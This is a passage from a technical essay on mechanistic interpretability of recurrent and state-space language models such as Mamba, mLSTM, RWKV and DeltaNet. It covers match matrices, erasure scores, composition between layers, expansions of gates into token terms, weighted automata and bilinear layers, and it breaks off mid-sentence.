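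Koren and colleagues computed a token-level match matrix from the weights of their simplified Mamba layer. They trained the layer to read key-value pairs and then give the right value when a key reappeared. The layer's convolution spans two tokens, so the recurrence receives both the current token and the previous one at each position. The match matrix therefore has four blocks, one for each way of comparing either token at one position with either token at another.

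Koren and colleagues predicted that the only block that mattered would be the one comparing the current token x_t with x_{s−1}, the token just before the source. They also predicted that the layer's counterpart of an OV matrix would pass on only x_s. The trained weights had this structure almost exactly, although that block was more complicated than a simple test of whether two tokens are equal. When they removed the convolution, the layer failed the task completely.

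This is good evidence that a recurrent layer can have a readable QK circuit, but the case is favourable because the layer had no step sizes or decay, so the match was the entire mixing weight. In released models, the match differs from an attention score in ways that depend on the architecture.

In Mamba-2, all heads in a layer have the same match. *StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the heads share one query and one key vector, whereas gated linear attention, a close relative, has separate ones for each head. GPT-2 small has 12 QK matrices per layer, so each head can have a different match. Mamba-2's heads differ only in their step sizes, their decays and what they move. If the match between two tokens is zero, no head in the layer can carry anything from one to the other.

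In the original Mamba, the state entries of a channel decay at different rates, so the match and the decay don't separate completely. Let S = Δ_{s+1} + … + Δ_t be the sum of a channel's step sizes between the two tokens. The matrix that compares them is then

W_Cᵀ diag(e^{A_1 S}, …, e^{A_N S}) W_B

which equals W_Cᵀ W_B at S = 0 and loses its fast-decaying entries as S grows. Suppose a channel has two entries, with A = −1 and A = −4. At S = 0.8, the first keeps 45% of its strength and the second 4%, so by then the channel compares tokens almost entirely through the first entry. One can still compute the whole family of matrices from the weights, with S as the only unknown.

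This may matter less in practice. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) found in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* that mixing patterns vary relatively little across the channels of a Mamba layer, because B and C dominate them.

Mamba-3's rotations make the match between positions s and t depend on the tokens between them. *Mamba-3 Part 2* shows that the match becomes C_tᵀ R_t ⋯ R_{s+1} B_s. When the model solves parity by half-turns, each 1 in the input between s and t flips the sign of the match. A table of token pairs would then give the size of the match but not its sign.

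Trockman and colleagues also tested whether a good match helps a model learn. They trained 24-layer models to copy strings of 50 characters, initializing some with W_Cᵀ W_B close to the identity matrix so that similar inputs would match. This helped Mamba-2, and it helped more when the decays also started near 1. It made almost no difference in the original Mamba, where only the initialization of the decays had a significant effect. The original Mamba's trouble with copying thus seems to come more from forgetting than from a limited ability to compare inputs, at least early in training.

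### A score for erasure

Taking the logarithm of the decay turns a product into a sum:

−log(decay from s to t) = |A| Δ_{s+1} + … + |A| Δ_t

Each token therefore has an erasure score, |A| times its step size, and the scores of the tokens in between add up. In the earlier three-token example, where A = −1, raising token 2's step size from 0.1 to 2.0 cut token 1's factor at token 3 from 0.449 to 0.067. The change adds 1.9 to token 2's erasure score, which multiplies the weight of every token before token 2 by e^(−1.9) = 0.15, both at token 2 and at every later token.

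Any layer with a diagonal transition has erasure scores. In the original Mamba, a token has one score for each state entry, and these scores are all proportional to the channel's step size. The mLSTM's forget gate is σ(v), where v is linear in the input, so its erasure score is softplus(−v). In RWKV-6, the score for a key channel is exp(d_t). RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet have no such scores, because their transition matrices don't commute and the logarithm of their product is not the sum of their logarithms.

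In the first layer of Mamba-2, one can read the scores exactly from the weights. Mamba-2 computes its step sizes from the normalised stream without a convolution, and before the first layer the stream at each position holds only the token's embedding. The erasure score of a token for one head is then

|A| softplus(w_Δᵀ x + b)

where x is the normalised embedding and w_Δ the head's row of step-size weights. A layer with 24 heads and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 1.2 million such scores. That is a small table next to a single QK circuit, and sorting it would show which tokens do the most to clear each head's memory.

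The original Mamba applies the convolution and SiLU before computing the step size, so a first-layer score depends on a few consecutive tokens and their order. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) reports that the nonlinear convolution fuses neighbouring tokens asymmetrically, and attributes Mamba's difficulty in matching a sequence with its reverse to this asymmetry. A table with one score per token would therefore be an approximation.

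The step size also links how strongly a head writes a token to how much of its old state it erases. A step size of 2.0 leaves 13.5% of the old state in a head with A = −1 and 98% in a head with A = −0.01. A model can therefore write strongly without erasing much only in heads where |A| is small. The mLSTM avoids this link by computing its input and forget gates from different weights.

Mamba also erases information without regard to keys. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant whose step size varies across state entries instead of channels. If each entry stores the value for one key, the layer can replace an outdated value without changing the others. On a task that requires the most recent value for each token, the variant did at least as well as standard Mamba at every size tested.

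### What the decays do in trained models

Because erasure scores add up, a trained model must use smaller step sizes to remember something for longer. Huang and colleagues checked this on a task where the model must report the fifth token of a random sequence.

The models consisted of an embedding, one recurrent layer and an output layer, with no convolution or gate. On sequences of 50 tokens, Mamba scored 100% when its input included each token's position and 8% when it didn't. S4D scored 8% with positions and 9% without them. In successful Mamba models, the decay factors were mostly near 0 before the target token and mostly near 1 from then on, so the layer cleared its state until the target arrived and then kept it. A time-invariant layer such as S4D cannot do this. Because the solution uses positions, it provides little evidence about whether language models learn to erase at particular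 words.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh et al., 2025) studied decays in a full language model, Falcon Mamba 7B. The researchers gave the model lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. It recalled the first and last statements best. They then multiplied each channel's decays over the whole list and selected the channels in which more than 70% of state entries kept at least 70% of their strength. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

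In the three layers that had most of these channels, setting their decays to zero at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement. Doing the same to the same number of random channels had little effect. The product of decays identifies channels that the model depends on for early information. But Airlangga and colleagues computed this product on running text, which doesn't explain why the step sizes at the intervening tokens were small.

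Their other finding suggests that context is part of the explanation. When every statement used the same verb, recall of the middle statements was worse than when the verbs varied, and the researchers attribute this to larger step sizes. In the first layer, the repetition could raise the step size only by changing which tokens are next to each other. Deeper layers receive input that already contains information about the text so far, so their step sizes can depend on the repetition itself.

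A layer can lose information about a token in other ways too. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* measures this loss directly. It trains a second network to reconstruct texts of 4 to 256 tokens from the states of Mamba models, and finds much higher losses for tokens related to mathematics. Such a token may disappear because later tokens erase it, its own write strength is low, or it shares state directions with other tokens. Erasure scores would reveal only the first cause.

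Two theoretical studies examine what gates of this kind are useful for. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a one-layer model in which a single vector w_Δ sets the gate at every token. The gate is σ(w_Δᵀ x_t), and the old state is multiplied by one minus the gate. The model had to classify sequences that contained relevant and irrelevant features.

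When the label depended on which relevant feature was more common, gradient descent turned w_Δ towards the relevant features. When it depended on how close together two relevant tokens were, w_Δ turned away from the irrelevant features and barely changed along the relevant ones, which keeps irrelevant tokens from erasing the state. The proofs cover only this small model and artificial data, but they show that a vector readable from the weights can come to encode which tokens matter.

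*Gating is Weighting* (Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It shows that gated linear attention can carry out a form of gradient descent on those examples, in which the gates give each example a weight that depends on the data. Linear attention without gates cannot discount examples in this way, and the paper proves that gating does better in some settings.

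### Which parameter chooses the state entries

The step size controls how long a channel remembers but has little influence on which of the channel's state entries the layer uses. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured this in released models. In the original Mamba, a channel's output is an exact sum over its state entries, so one can compute the error from dropping any set of them.

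For each stretch of text, Bhattacharya kept the half of the entries that contributed most to that text and compared the error with that from keeping one fixed half, chosen on other texts. If the ratio of the two errors is 1, the same entries matter in every text. In the middle layers of Mamba-130M it was 0.70, so the useful entries changed from text to text. Bhattacharya then replaced one parameter at a time by its average over many texts:

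| Parameter held at its average | Mamba-130M, middle layers | Mamba-2 130M, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Write vector B | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Read vector C | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Step size Δ | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Most of the variation comes from B and some from C, which are the two sides of the match. The step size can contribute little because all entries of a channel share it. In the original Mamba, it can affect entries differently only because their values of A differ, and in Mamba-2 the entries share the same A as well. The step size can still be important, since a layer can forget a great deal while using the same entries throughout.

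Bhattacharya also estimated that about two of the 16 entries carry a channel's output in the first and last layers, and between five and eight in the middle of the network. A channel's match matrix can have rank 16, but the channel seems to use only part of that rank on a given text.

### Comparison with softmax

A softmax weight also depends on tokens other than s and t, through its denominator. The two kinds of dependence differ in which tokens count, as one can see from the ratio of the weights that token t gives to two earlier tokens, s and a later one s′. In a softmax head, the ratio is

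α_{t,s} / α_{t,s′} = exp(score(t,s) − score(t,s′))

The denominator cancels, so no other token affects the ratio. In a Mamba-2 head, it is

α_{t,s} / α_{t,s′} = (C_tᵀ B_s Δ_s) / (C_tᵀ B_{s′} Δ_{s′}) · exp(A (Δ_{s+1} + … + Δ_{s′}))

Here s′ and the tokens between s and s′ do affect the ratio. Tokens after s′ reduce both weights by the same factor, and tokens before s affect neither.

Softmax competition and erasure also differ in whether a later token can undo them. A softmax denominator depends on the query, so a word that gets most of the attention at one token may get almost none at the next. An erasure score is the same for every later query. In a head with A = −1, a token with a step size of 2.0 reduces the older contents to 13.5% of their former strength, and they stay at or below that level for every later token. This makes erasure simpler to read, since it needs one number per token,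 while softmax competition needs one per pair. But the layer has to erase contents before there is any information about which ones later tokens will use.

RWKV-4 and the mLSTM have a denominator as well as a decay. Leaving aside RWKV-4's bonus for the current token, the logarithm of its mixing weight in one channel is

log α_{t,s} = k_s − (t − s) w − log q_t

This formula has no term that matches a query against a key. The key k_s acts as a score for the source token alone. It is linear in the stream, apart from normalisation and the token shift, so it splits into paths with no intervening softplus. The normaliser q_t depends on every token so far, but it is the same for all sources and cancels in the ratio of two weights.

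The mLSTM has all the parts at once:

α_{t,s} = (q_tᵀ k_s) · i_s · (f_t ⋯ f_{s+1}) / max(|n_tᵀ q_t|, 1)

The vector n_t is the sum of the keys weighted by the same gates, so n_tᵀ q_t is the sum of all the numerators for token t. These can cancel, so the sum can be small even when individual terms are large, and the lower limit of 1 on the denominator keeps the weights from growing without bound. The logarithm of i_s is linear in the layer's input, apart from the cap that xLSTM 7B adds. An analyst can therefore split a token's write strength into factors contributed by earlier layers, but the normaliser is still a single number that depends on the whole text, as in softmax.

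### How one recurrent layer can affect the next

Since the mixing weight has more parts than an attention score, a recurrent layer offers earlier layers more ways to influence it. An attention head has three, V-, K- and Q-composition. A Mamba-2 layer has five:

| Signal that the earlier layer changes | Effect in the later layer | Transformer counterpart | Steps between the stream and the signal |
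|---|---|---|---|
| Input u_s | What token s contributes | V-composition | Convolution, SiLU |
| Write vector B_s | Which later tokens match s | K-composition | Convolution, SiLU |
| Read vector C_t | Which earlier tokens t matches | Q-composition | Convolution, SiLU |
| Step size Δ_r | How strongly the layer writes token r, and how much of everything before r it keeps | None | Softplus |
| Output gate z_t | Which channels of the result reach the stream at t | None | SiLU |

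For the mLSTM, the step-size row becomes two rows, because an earlier layer can change the input gate and forget gate separately. RWKV-7 adds composition through the key that determines what to remove from the state.

Composition through the step size lets a token change how information passes between two other tokens. For example, if a first layer detects the end of a paragraph and raises the second layer's step sizes at that token, it clears the second layer's state without moving any information there itself. In a transformer, a token can affect the attention weight between two others only by drawing attention away through the softmax.

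This kind of composition is easy to expand in one respect. The argument of the softplus contains only one residual stream, so it splits into single paths and not into pairs of paths as a QK score does. For a second-layer head at token r, apart from that layer's normalisation, the argument is

v_r = b + w_Δᵀ W_E e_r + Σ_d Σ_{q≤r} β^{(d)}_{r,q} (w_Δᵀ W_out[:,d]) (W_in[d,:] W_E e_q)

where d runs over the channels of the first layer. The first bracket is a single number that doesn't depend on the text. It measures how far channel d pushes the head towards erasing. The expansion stops at the softplus, and going further requires a series expansion.

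The output gate can do all of the matching. Huang and colleagues construct a one-layer Mamba block with a time-invariant S4D recurrence, where B and C are constants, and prove that it can solve the same kind of key-and-value task that Koren and colleagues used. The block reserves a group of channels for each key and stores each value in its key's group. When a key appears again, the output gate opens only that key's group.

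For κ keys and a vocabulary of size V, the width this solution needs grows like κ log V, compared with κ + log V for the construction with a selective Mamba layer and log κ + log V for Mamba-2. In training experiments on the task, all three architectures began to succeed at sizes close to these predictions. The block in the S4D version compares tokens, but an analyst who looked only at B and C would not find the comparison there.

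### Measuring composition from the weights

Elhage and colleagues measured composition by the relative size of a product of weight matrices, and this measure is easy to apply to Mamba-2. The matrices for all five signals act directly on the normalised stream, so one can multiply each of them by the output matrix of an earlier layer. For the step size, the relative size is the cosine of the angle between w_Δ and the column W_out[:,d]. All heads in a layer share B and C, so each pair of an earlier channel and a later layer has one K-composition value and one Q-composition value.

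The original Mamba is less convenient because only the output gate has its own connection to the stream. The other four signals share the matrix W_in, the convolution and the SiLU before they separate. The product of W_in and an earlier layer's output matrix shows that the recurrence reads a direction, but not whether it uses that direction as content, for matching or for erasing. Multiplying further by W_B, W_C or the step-size matrix gives an estimate that ignores the SiLU.

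Even in Mamba-2, these numbers would measure only the capacity for composition. The effect of an increase in the softplus's argument depends on its starting value. With A = −1, raising the argument from 2 to 4 reduces the fraction of the state that survives a single token from 12% to 2%, while raising it from −8 to −6 reduces that fraction only from 99.97% to 99.75%. But if the second change applies to 1,000 tokens in a row, the fraction that survives all of them falls from 72% to 8%. The cosine between weight vectors is the same in all these cases, so one would also need typical step sizes from real text.

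None of the studies of selectivity discussed here reports such composition values for a trained language model. Koren and colleagues come closest to a weight-level analysis, but they analyzed a single layer after removing its step sizes and gates. Bhattacharya, Huang and colleagues, and Airlangga and colleagues measured step sizes, decays or state entries while a model processed text.

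## Can the gates be expanded in terms of tokens instead of being fixed?

We can multiply out the gates along with everything else instead of recording their values, so that each term contains only weights and tokens. The easiest case is a decay that is a linear function of the input.

### One bracket for each later token

Take a state with one entry and an input u_t that is a single number:

h_t = (a + b u_t) h_{t−1} + c u_t

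Here a, b and c are learned constants. Unrolling the recurrence gives

h_t = Σ_{s≤t} c u_s · (a + b u_{s+1}) ⋯ (a + b u_t)

Each token after s, up to and including t, supplies one bracket. Multiplying out means picking either a or b u_r from each bracket, in every possible way. For a token two positions back, the brackets give

a² + ab u_{t−1} + ab u_t + b² u_{t−1} u_t

In general there is one term for each subset R of the tokens after s:

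a^{t−s−|R|} b^{|R|} Π_{r∈R} u_r

where |R| is the number of tokens in the subset. The coefficients depend only on the weights, so the expansion holds for every text. But there are 2^{t−s} terms, which is about a million for a token 20 positions back and about 10³⁰ for one 100 positions back. Including u_s, the degree rises to t − s + 1, whereas in a RetNet layer it stays at 3 at every distance.

The terms of highest degree can make up the whole computation. With a = 0 and b = c = 1, the recurrence becomes h_t = u_t (h_{t−1} + 1), which gives the length of the current run of ones. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 it gives 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3. The only terms left in the expansion are products of all the tokens from s to t, so dropping the high-degree terms would make the layer miscount long runs.

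In *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers*, Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on this counting task with strings of 20 digits. One selective layer with two channels reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for four softmax attention layers of the same width. The researchers interpret the degree of a term as the number of tokens that interact in it.

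### When a few terms are enough

The expansion becomes shorter if we write the decay at token r as ā + δ_r, where ā is the head's average decay. The leading term is then a power of ā, as in a time-invariant layer, and the other terms are corrections for tokens whose decays differ from the average.

Suppose ā is 0.8 and five tokens follow token s. In one text, their decays are 0.82, 0.78, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.83. In another, four are 0.99 and one is 0.04. The table shows how the estimated product of the five decays changes as we include terms with more deviations.

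| Most deviations in one term | Number of terms | Steady decays | Selective decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.340 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.340 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.340 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 31 | 0.340 | 0.039 |
| 5 (exact) | 32 | 0.340 | 0.038 |

For the steady text, six terms give the answer to three decimal places. The steady text's decays correspond to step sizes between 0.19 and 0.25 in a Mamba head with A = −1. For the selective text, which has step sizes of 0.01 and 3.2, the six-term estimate is more than eight times too large.

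Truncation works in the selective case if we choose a different reference value. If we measure from 0.99, four of the deviations are zero and two terms give the exact answer, 0.951 − 0.913 = 0.038. Truncation therefore works when deviations are small, or when they are large but rare. If the gates at m tokens differ from the reference value, at most 2^m terms remain.

Small deviations from the average decay still add up over long distances. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of σ relative to that average, the terms with m deviations over n tokens have a typical combined size of about (σ√n)^m / √(m!), relative to the leading term. At σ = 0.02 and n = 100, this is 0.2 for single deviations and 0.03 for pairs. At n = 2,500, these rise to 1 and 0.7, so a short expansion no longer works.

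The decays in Huang and colleagues' recall models were mostly near 0 or near 1, so an average decay would be a poor reference value for them. A reference of 1 would suit the stretches where those models kept their state.

### Polynomials in place of the softplus and exponential

Mamba's decay is a nonlinear function of its input. With A = −1, it equals exp(−softplus(v)) = 1/(1 + e^v), where v is the argument of the softplus. The Taylor series of this function around v = 0 converges only for |v| < π, so adding terms doesn't improve the approximation when |v| is larger.

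Cohen-Karlik and colleagues instead trained models with polynomials in those places from the start, using 12-layer language models of about 30 million parameters and small image classifiers. They also tried removing the step size from the write term, so that it affected only the decay.

| Variant | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recurrence | 25.73 | 81.02% |
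| Polynomial decay | 26.42 | 80.28% |
| No step size in the write term | 29.49 | 79.36% |
| Both changes | 31.12 | 78.62% |

Polynomial decays do little damage at this scale. Most of the damage in the last row comes from the other change, which a polynomial expansion doesn't need because a polynomial step size can also multiply the write term.

But these models still have SiLU functions around each recurrence, so the expansion is polynomial only inside the recurrence. It also has more terms than before. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues suggest approximating the softplus with one quadratic and the exponential with another. Composing them gives a polynomial of degree 4 in v, so each bracket has five terms, and the expansion has 5^{t−s} terms for a token at distance t − s.

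They use the polynomial form to compare architectures, not to find circuits. Their main theorem is that four stacked Mamba layers can represent any polynomial of bounded degree in a sequence of numbers, while the number of layers linear attention needs grows with the logarithm of the degree. The construction removes the SiLU functions and assumes learned position embeddings, padding and as many channels as necessary. The theorem doesn't establish whether training would produce such a solution.

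### Chains of keys in delta-rule layers

DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the decay a_t:

H_t = (I − η_t k_t k_tᵀ) H_{t−1} + η_t k_t v_tᵀ, y_t = H_tᵀ q_t

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, made it practical to train at scale. Unrolling the recurrence gives the mixing weight

α_{t,s} = q_tᵀ (I − η_t k_t k_tᵀ) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} k_{s+1} k_{s+1}ᵀ) k_s η_s

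The brackets are now matrices, but we can multiply them out in the same way, by picking either I or −η_r k_r k_rᵀ from each. Picking the key product at two tokens p and r, with p before r, gives the term

η_r η_p η_s · (q_tᵀ k_r) (k_rᵀ k_p) (k_pᵀ k_s)

This is a chain of matches from the query back to the source. Terms with an odd number of intermediate tokens are negative, because they subtract what those tokens removed from the state. The term with both p and r is positive because r can remove only what p has left, which the two single-token terms don't account for.

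Unlike decays, these brackets don't commute. Suppose token s has the key (1, 0) and is followed by two tokens, p with the key (0.6, 0.8) and r with the key (0, 1). Every η is 1, and the last token reads the state with the query (0.6, 0.8). The direct match between the query and s is 0.6. The chain through p alone contributes −0.6, and the chain through r alone contributes 0 because r's key is orthogonal to s's.

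The contribution of the chain through both tokens depends on their order. If p comes first, the chain contributes 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.384, which is the final mixing weight. If r comes first, the chain contributes 0, so the mixing weight is 0.

With diagonal transitions, swapping the two tokens would leave the decay unchanged. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) show in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* that recurrences of this kind can track only conditions, such as parity, for which the order of the inputs doesn't matter. This remains true when the diagonal entries are complex numbers, which act as rotations like those in Mamba-3.

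The chains compare one token's key with another's, which a transformer doesn't do. If keys were linear in the residual stream, the matrix for this comparison would be W_Kᵀ W_K, which can be computed directly from the weights. But DeltaNet passes its keys through SiLU and scales them to length one. In the first layer, if there is no short convolution, each vocabulary entry still has one fixed key, so one can tabulate all the key-to-key matches exactly. In deeper layers, the SiLU prevents the match from splitting into paths.

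In RWKV-7, each bracket offers a choice between the diagonal decay and the removal term. The decays of the skipped tokens then sit inside the comparisons. If r is the first token in a chain after s, its link to s is

κ_rᵀ diag(w_{r−1} ⊙ ⋯ ⊙ w_{s+1}) k_s

This expands the removals while still holding the decays fixed. Gated DeltaNet is simpler because its decays are single numbers, which factor out and leave the same chains as in DeltaNet.

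One need not list the chains to add them up. For a text of L tokens, let N be the L × L matrix with entries η_r k_rᵀ k_s for s < r and zeros elsewhere. Then

(I + N)⁻¹ = I − N + N² − N³ + …

where N^m sums all chains with m key-to-key links. The series ends by itself, because a chain can't have more links than there are later tokens. Yang and colleagues use this inverse to train the layer in parallel. They also derive the full table of mixing weights from it and suggest that the table could be of interest for interpreting recurrent networks. Muca Cirone and Salvi (2025), in *ParallelFlow*, extend the inverse to layers that remove and write several keys per token.

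The powers of N also give a natural place to truncate the expansion. For random keys of length one in d dimensions, a single match has a typical size of 1/√d. Summed over n intermediate tokens, the chains with one intermediate token are about √(n/d) times as large as the direct match. With 128-dimensional keys, these chains are about as large as the direct match after 128 tokens. With more than 128 tokens, the keys can't all be orthogonal, so removals are unavoidable and long chains matter. Trained keys aren't random, and a repeated word can produce a match near 1 at any distance.

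### Grouping the terms by order

With several gates, the expansion contains many terms that share a coefficient. Consider a recurrence with gates g¹, g² and so on, each of which multiplies the state by its own matrix:

h_t = (I + g¹_t A_1 + g²_t A_2 + …) h_{t−1} + B u_t

Multiplying out and choosing gate 1 at some token and gate 2 at a later one always gives the matrix product A_2 A_1, whichever two tokens they were. We can therefore collect all such terms into

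A_2 A_1 · Σ_{p<r} g¹_p g²_r

The matrix product depends only on the weights, and the sum depends only on the gates along the text. Each sequence of gates, called a word, has one such sum. In continuous time, the sums become integrals, and all of them together form the signature of the gates' path.

*Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models* (Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to Mamba and its relatives by writing them as linear controlled differential equations, which are continuous-time recurrences linear in their state. The paper uses a classical result that the state equals an infinite sum over words, where each word's coefficient is a product of weight matrices. Models with the same gates have the same features and differ only in their coefficients.

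For a single Mamba state entry with one gate, this expansion sums back to the original decay. The sum for a word of length m is S^m/m!, where S is the total step size between the two tokens. Adding these sums over all m, each weighted by A^m, gives exp(AS). The expansion therefore contains no information beyond S, which is why adding up erasure scores was enough.

Muca Cirone and colleagues prove that this limitation is general:

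- With dense transition matrices and a large enough state, the weight on an earlier input can approximate any continuous function of the gates' whole path since then.
- With diagonal matrices, it can approximate only functions of how much each gate has accumulated since then. Mamba's form is narrower still, because each channel has a single gate of its own.
- Stacking diagonal layers recovers the dense case, but only in the limit of many layers.

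The proofs work in continuous time and replace the softplus with a function that is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones. They also treat the read vector as outside the recurrence, so the theorems don't cover the match between C_t and B_s. Most importantly for circuits, the theory takes the gates as given. The signature organises the products of gates, but it doesn't express a gate in terms of tokens.

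The theorems also imply a trade-off between expressive power and short expansions. If the matrices commute, reordering a word leaves its coefficient unchanged. Ten gates form 100,000 words of length five, and with diagonal matrices, which commute, these words share 2,002 coefficients. With dense matrices, every word can have its own coefficient, which lets the layer respond to order.

The later paper *Structured Linear CDEs* (Walker, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that several kinds of matrix that need less computation than dense ones, including block-diagonal and sparse matrices, can approximate the same functions. If the transition matrices are drawn at random, the probability that some linear readout approximates a given function tends to 1 as the state grows. For block-diagonal matrices, the largest block must grow too. For the diagonal-plus-low-rank matrices of the DeltaNet family,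 the known proof requires the rank to grow, so it doesn't cover DeltaNet or RWKV-7, which add a single rank-one term per token.

Walker and colleagues leave open what happens at a fixed state size, and their experiments show that this question matters. They trained two-layer models on four state-tracking tasks and tested them on longer sequences, where guessing scores 35%. A block-diagonal variant averaged 81.3% and a diagonal one 71.6%, but a variant based on Walsh–Hadamard matrices, which also has the theoretical guarantee, averaged only 60.1%. RWKV-7 averaged 54.6%, below Mamba's 60.8%.

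### Expanding in the inputs themselves

The Volterra series expands a system's output in its inputs, so no gates remain. It is named after Vito Volterra, whom *Functional Expansions* (2022) describes as arguably the first mathematician to study such expansions. In discrete time, as *Volterra Neural Networks (VNNs)* (2019) writes it, the series is

y_t = Σ_i K¹_i u_{t−i} + Σ_{i,j} K²_{i,j} u_{t−i} u_{t−j} + …

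The first kernel is that of a time-invariant layer, and the second gives a weight to each pair of distances. For the recurrence with decay a + b u_t, the first kernel is c a^d, and the second gives a pair of inputs the weight c b a^{d−1}, where d is the distance of the older input.

According to *Functional Expansions*, one can recover the kernels from the system's response to brief impulses. An analyst could therefore measure them without access to the weights. However, the series expands around a flat input, and ordinary text has no natural equivalent of one. The softplus would also need its own power series, which converges only over the limited range described above.

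Having a Volterra series also does not show that a network is simple. *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory* (2020) derives one for noisy recurrent networks that are nonlinear in their own state, and shows that composing two networks gives another such series. The practical limit is the size of the kernels. A filter of order K that looks back over L inputs has L^K coefficients, so order 3 over 1,000 tokens requires a billion, even with a single channel. *KVNN* (2026) still describes this growth as a recognised challenge of Volterra filters.

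### Gates as tables: weighted automata

Because the vocabulary is finite, each gate in the first layer of a model with no convolution can be written as a table with one entry per vocabulary item, like the erasure scores of Mamba-2. Looking up a gate in this table is linear in the token's one-hot vector, even though the softplus used to compute the entries is nonlinear.

A weighted automaton formalises this. It has a finite set of states, and each token assigns a weight to every transition between them. The score of a text is the sum over all routes through the states, where each route contributes the product of its weights.

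Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, show that two states are enough for a gated recurrence of the form h_t = f_t h_{t−1} + u_t. The automaton waits in its starting state with weight 1, moves to the other state at some token s with weight u_s, and then stays there, multiplying by f_r at each later token. The route that moves at token s has the weight

u_s · f_{s+1} ⋯ f_t

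and the sum over all routes is h_t. There is one route per source token, so t routes replace the exponentially many subsets. This is the same sum as a fixed-gate expansion, but its factors now come from a table that covers every text.

Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove a more general equivalence between weighted automata and linear second-order recurrent networks. These networks compute each new state from products of input entries and old state entries, with no other nonlinearity. On sequences of discrete symbols, a network with n state entries can compute exactly the same functions as a weighted automaton with n states. Each symbol has its own n × n transition matrix.

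Recurrences with a write term fit this form if a constant entry is added to the state. This covers the matrix memory and the normaliser in the first mLSTM layer of xLSTM 7B, because the model has no convolution and each gate in that layer depends on only one token. The layer's output does not fit the form, because computing it requires dividing the memory term by the normaliser term.

A convolution makes the automaton much larger, because each state must also encode the recent tokens. Peng and colleagues find that a window of K tokens requires on the order of 2V^{K−1} states for a vocabulary of size V. A window of four tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 would require about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ states, and they concede that the result is then more conceptual than practical.

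Depth is a bigger obstacle because a second-layer gate depends on the first layer's output, and so on the whole text so far. A table indexed by the current token can't contain such a gate. The equivalence with weighted automata also fails for some recurrences that are nonlinear in their own state. Peng and colleagues conjectured that it fails for LSTMs and two simpler networks. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) reports a later proof for LSTMs whose gates are pushed to their extreme values, but under the same condition the two simpler networks are equivalent to weighted automata.

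### The explosion of terms

A second layer also gives the original subset expansion far more terms. In a model as wide as Mamba-130M, each bracket of a linear second-layer decay has 1,538 parts: a constant, the token's embedding and the outputs of 1,536 first-layer channels. Multiplying out ten brackets gives about 7 × 10³¹ terms, even before dividing any channel's output among its source tokens.

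Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reportedly ran into this problem in 2022, when they tried to interpret ordinary neural networks by splitting them into terms of different orders. They did not publish the work. An exponential number of polynomial terms would be an obstacle even in a network with only polynomial operations.

There is less to understand than there are terms, though, because the coefficients are far from independent. In the single-entry recurrence, three constants determine all of them. Rabusseau and colleagues make this point more generally using tensor trains, which store a huge table of coefficients as a chain of small factors. A function of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs, but an automaton with 16 states needs only 12.8 million transition weights.

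One can also compute the smallest possible number of states. It equals the rank of the table that lists the function's value for every pairing of a beginning and a continuation of a text. This table generalises the Hankel matrix of a time-invariant layer. But in a compact factored form, the factors are the recurrence's own transition matrices, up to a change of basis, so this form gives back the original layer rather than a list of readable paths.

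Peng and colleagues instead changed the model so that only one route counts. They replaced the sum over routes with a maximum and the products with sums, so that each state value traces back to a single source token. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, this raised perplexity from 69.2 to 71.7 for a two-layer model and from 65.2 to 66.9 for a larger three-layer model.

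## How do bilinear layers avoid the problem, and could a recurrent model be built the same way?

Another response to the explosion of terms is to train models whose only nonlinearity is the product of linear functions. Most of this work is on transformers, where bilinear layers replace the MLPs.

### The bilinear layer

A bilinear layer with input x computes

D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

L and R are matrices that each turn x into a vector of hidden units, and D maps the product of the two vectors back to the stream. This is a SwiGLU layer without its SiLU. Written out, the i-th output is

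Σ_{j,k} T_{ijk} x_j x_k, with T_{ijk} = Σ_h D_{ih} L_{hj} R_{hk}

T is a third-order tensor, a table of numbers with three indices. Each entry gives the effect of one pair of input coordinates on one output coordinate and doesn't depend on the input.

In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) explains the advantage of bilinear layers over an ordinary MLP. We can write an MLP's hidden unit φ(v) as m · v, where v is linear in the input and m = φ(v)/v is the ratio that *TensorLens* holds fixed. But we must compute φ(v) to find m, so writing the unit this way doesn't explain when it is active. In a bilinear layer, the factor that multiplies each entry of Lx is an entry of Rx, which is linear in the input, so we can split it into paths like any other linear function, without recording its value.

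The layer as written produces only products of pairs of input coordinates, so it has no terms linear in x. Appending a constant 1 to the input adds linear terms, because the product of a coordinate and 1 is the coordinate itself.

### Adding the layer to the path expansion

Suppose the stream is x = p + q, where p and q arrived by different paths. Then

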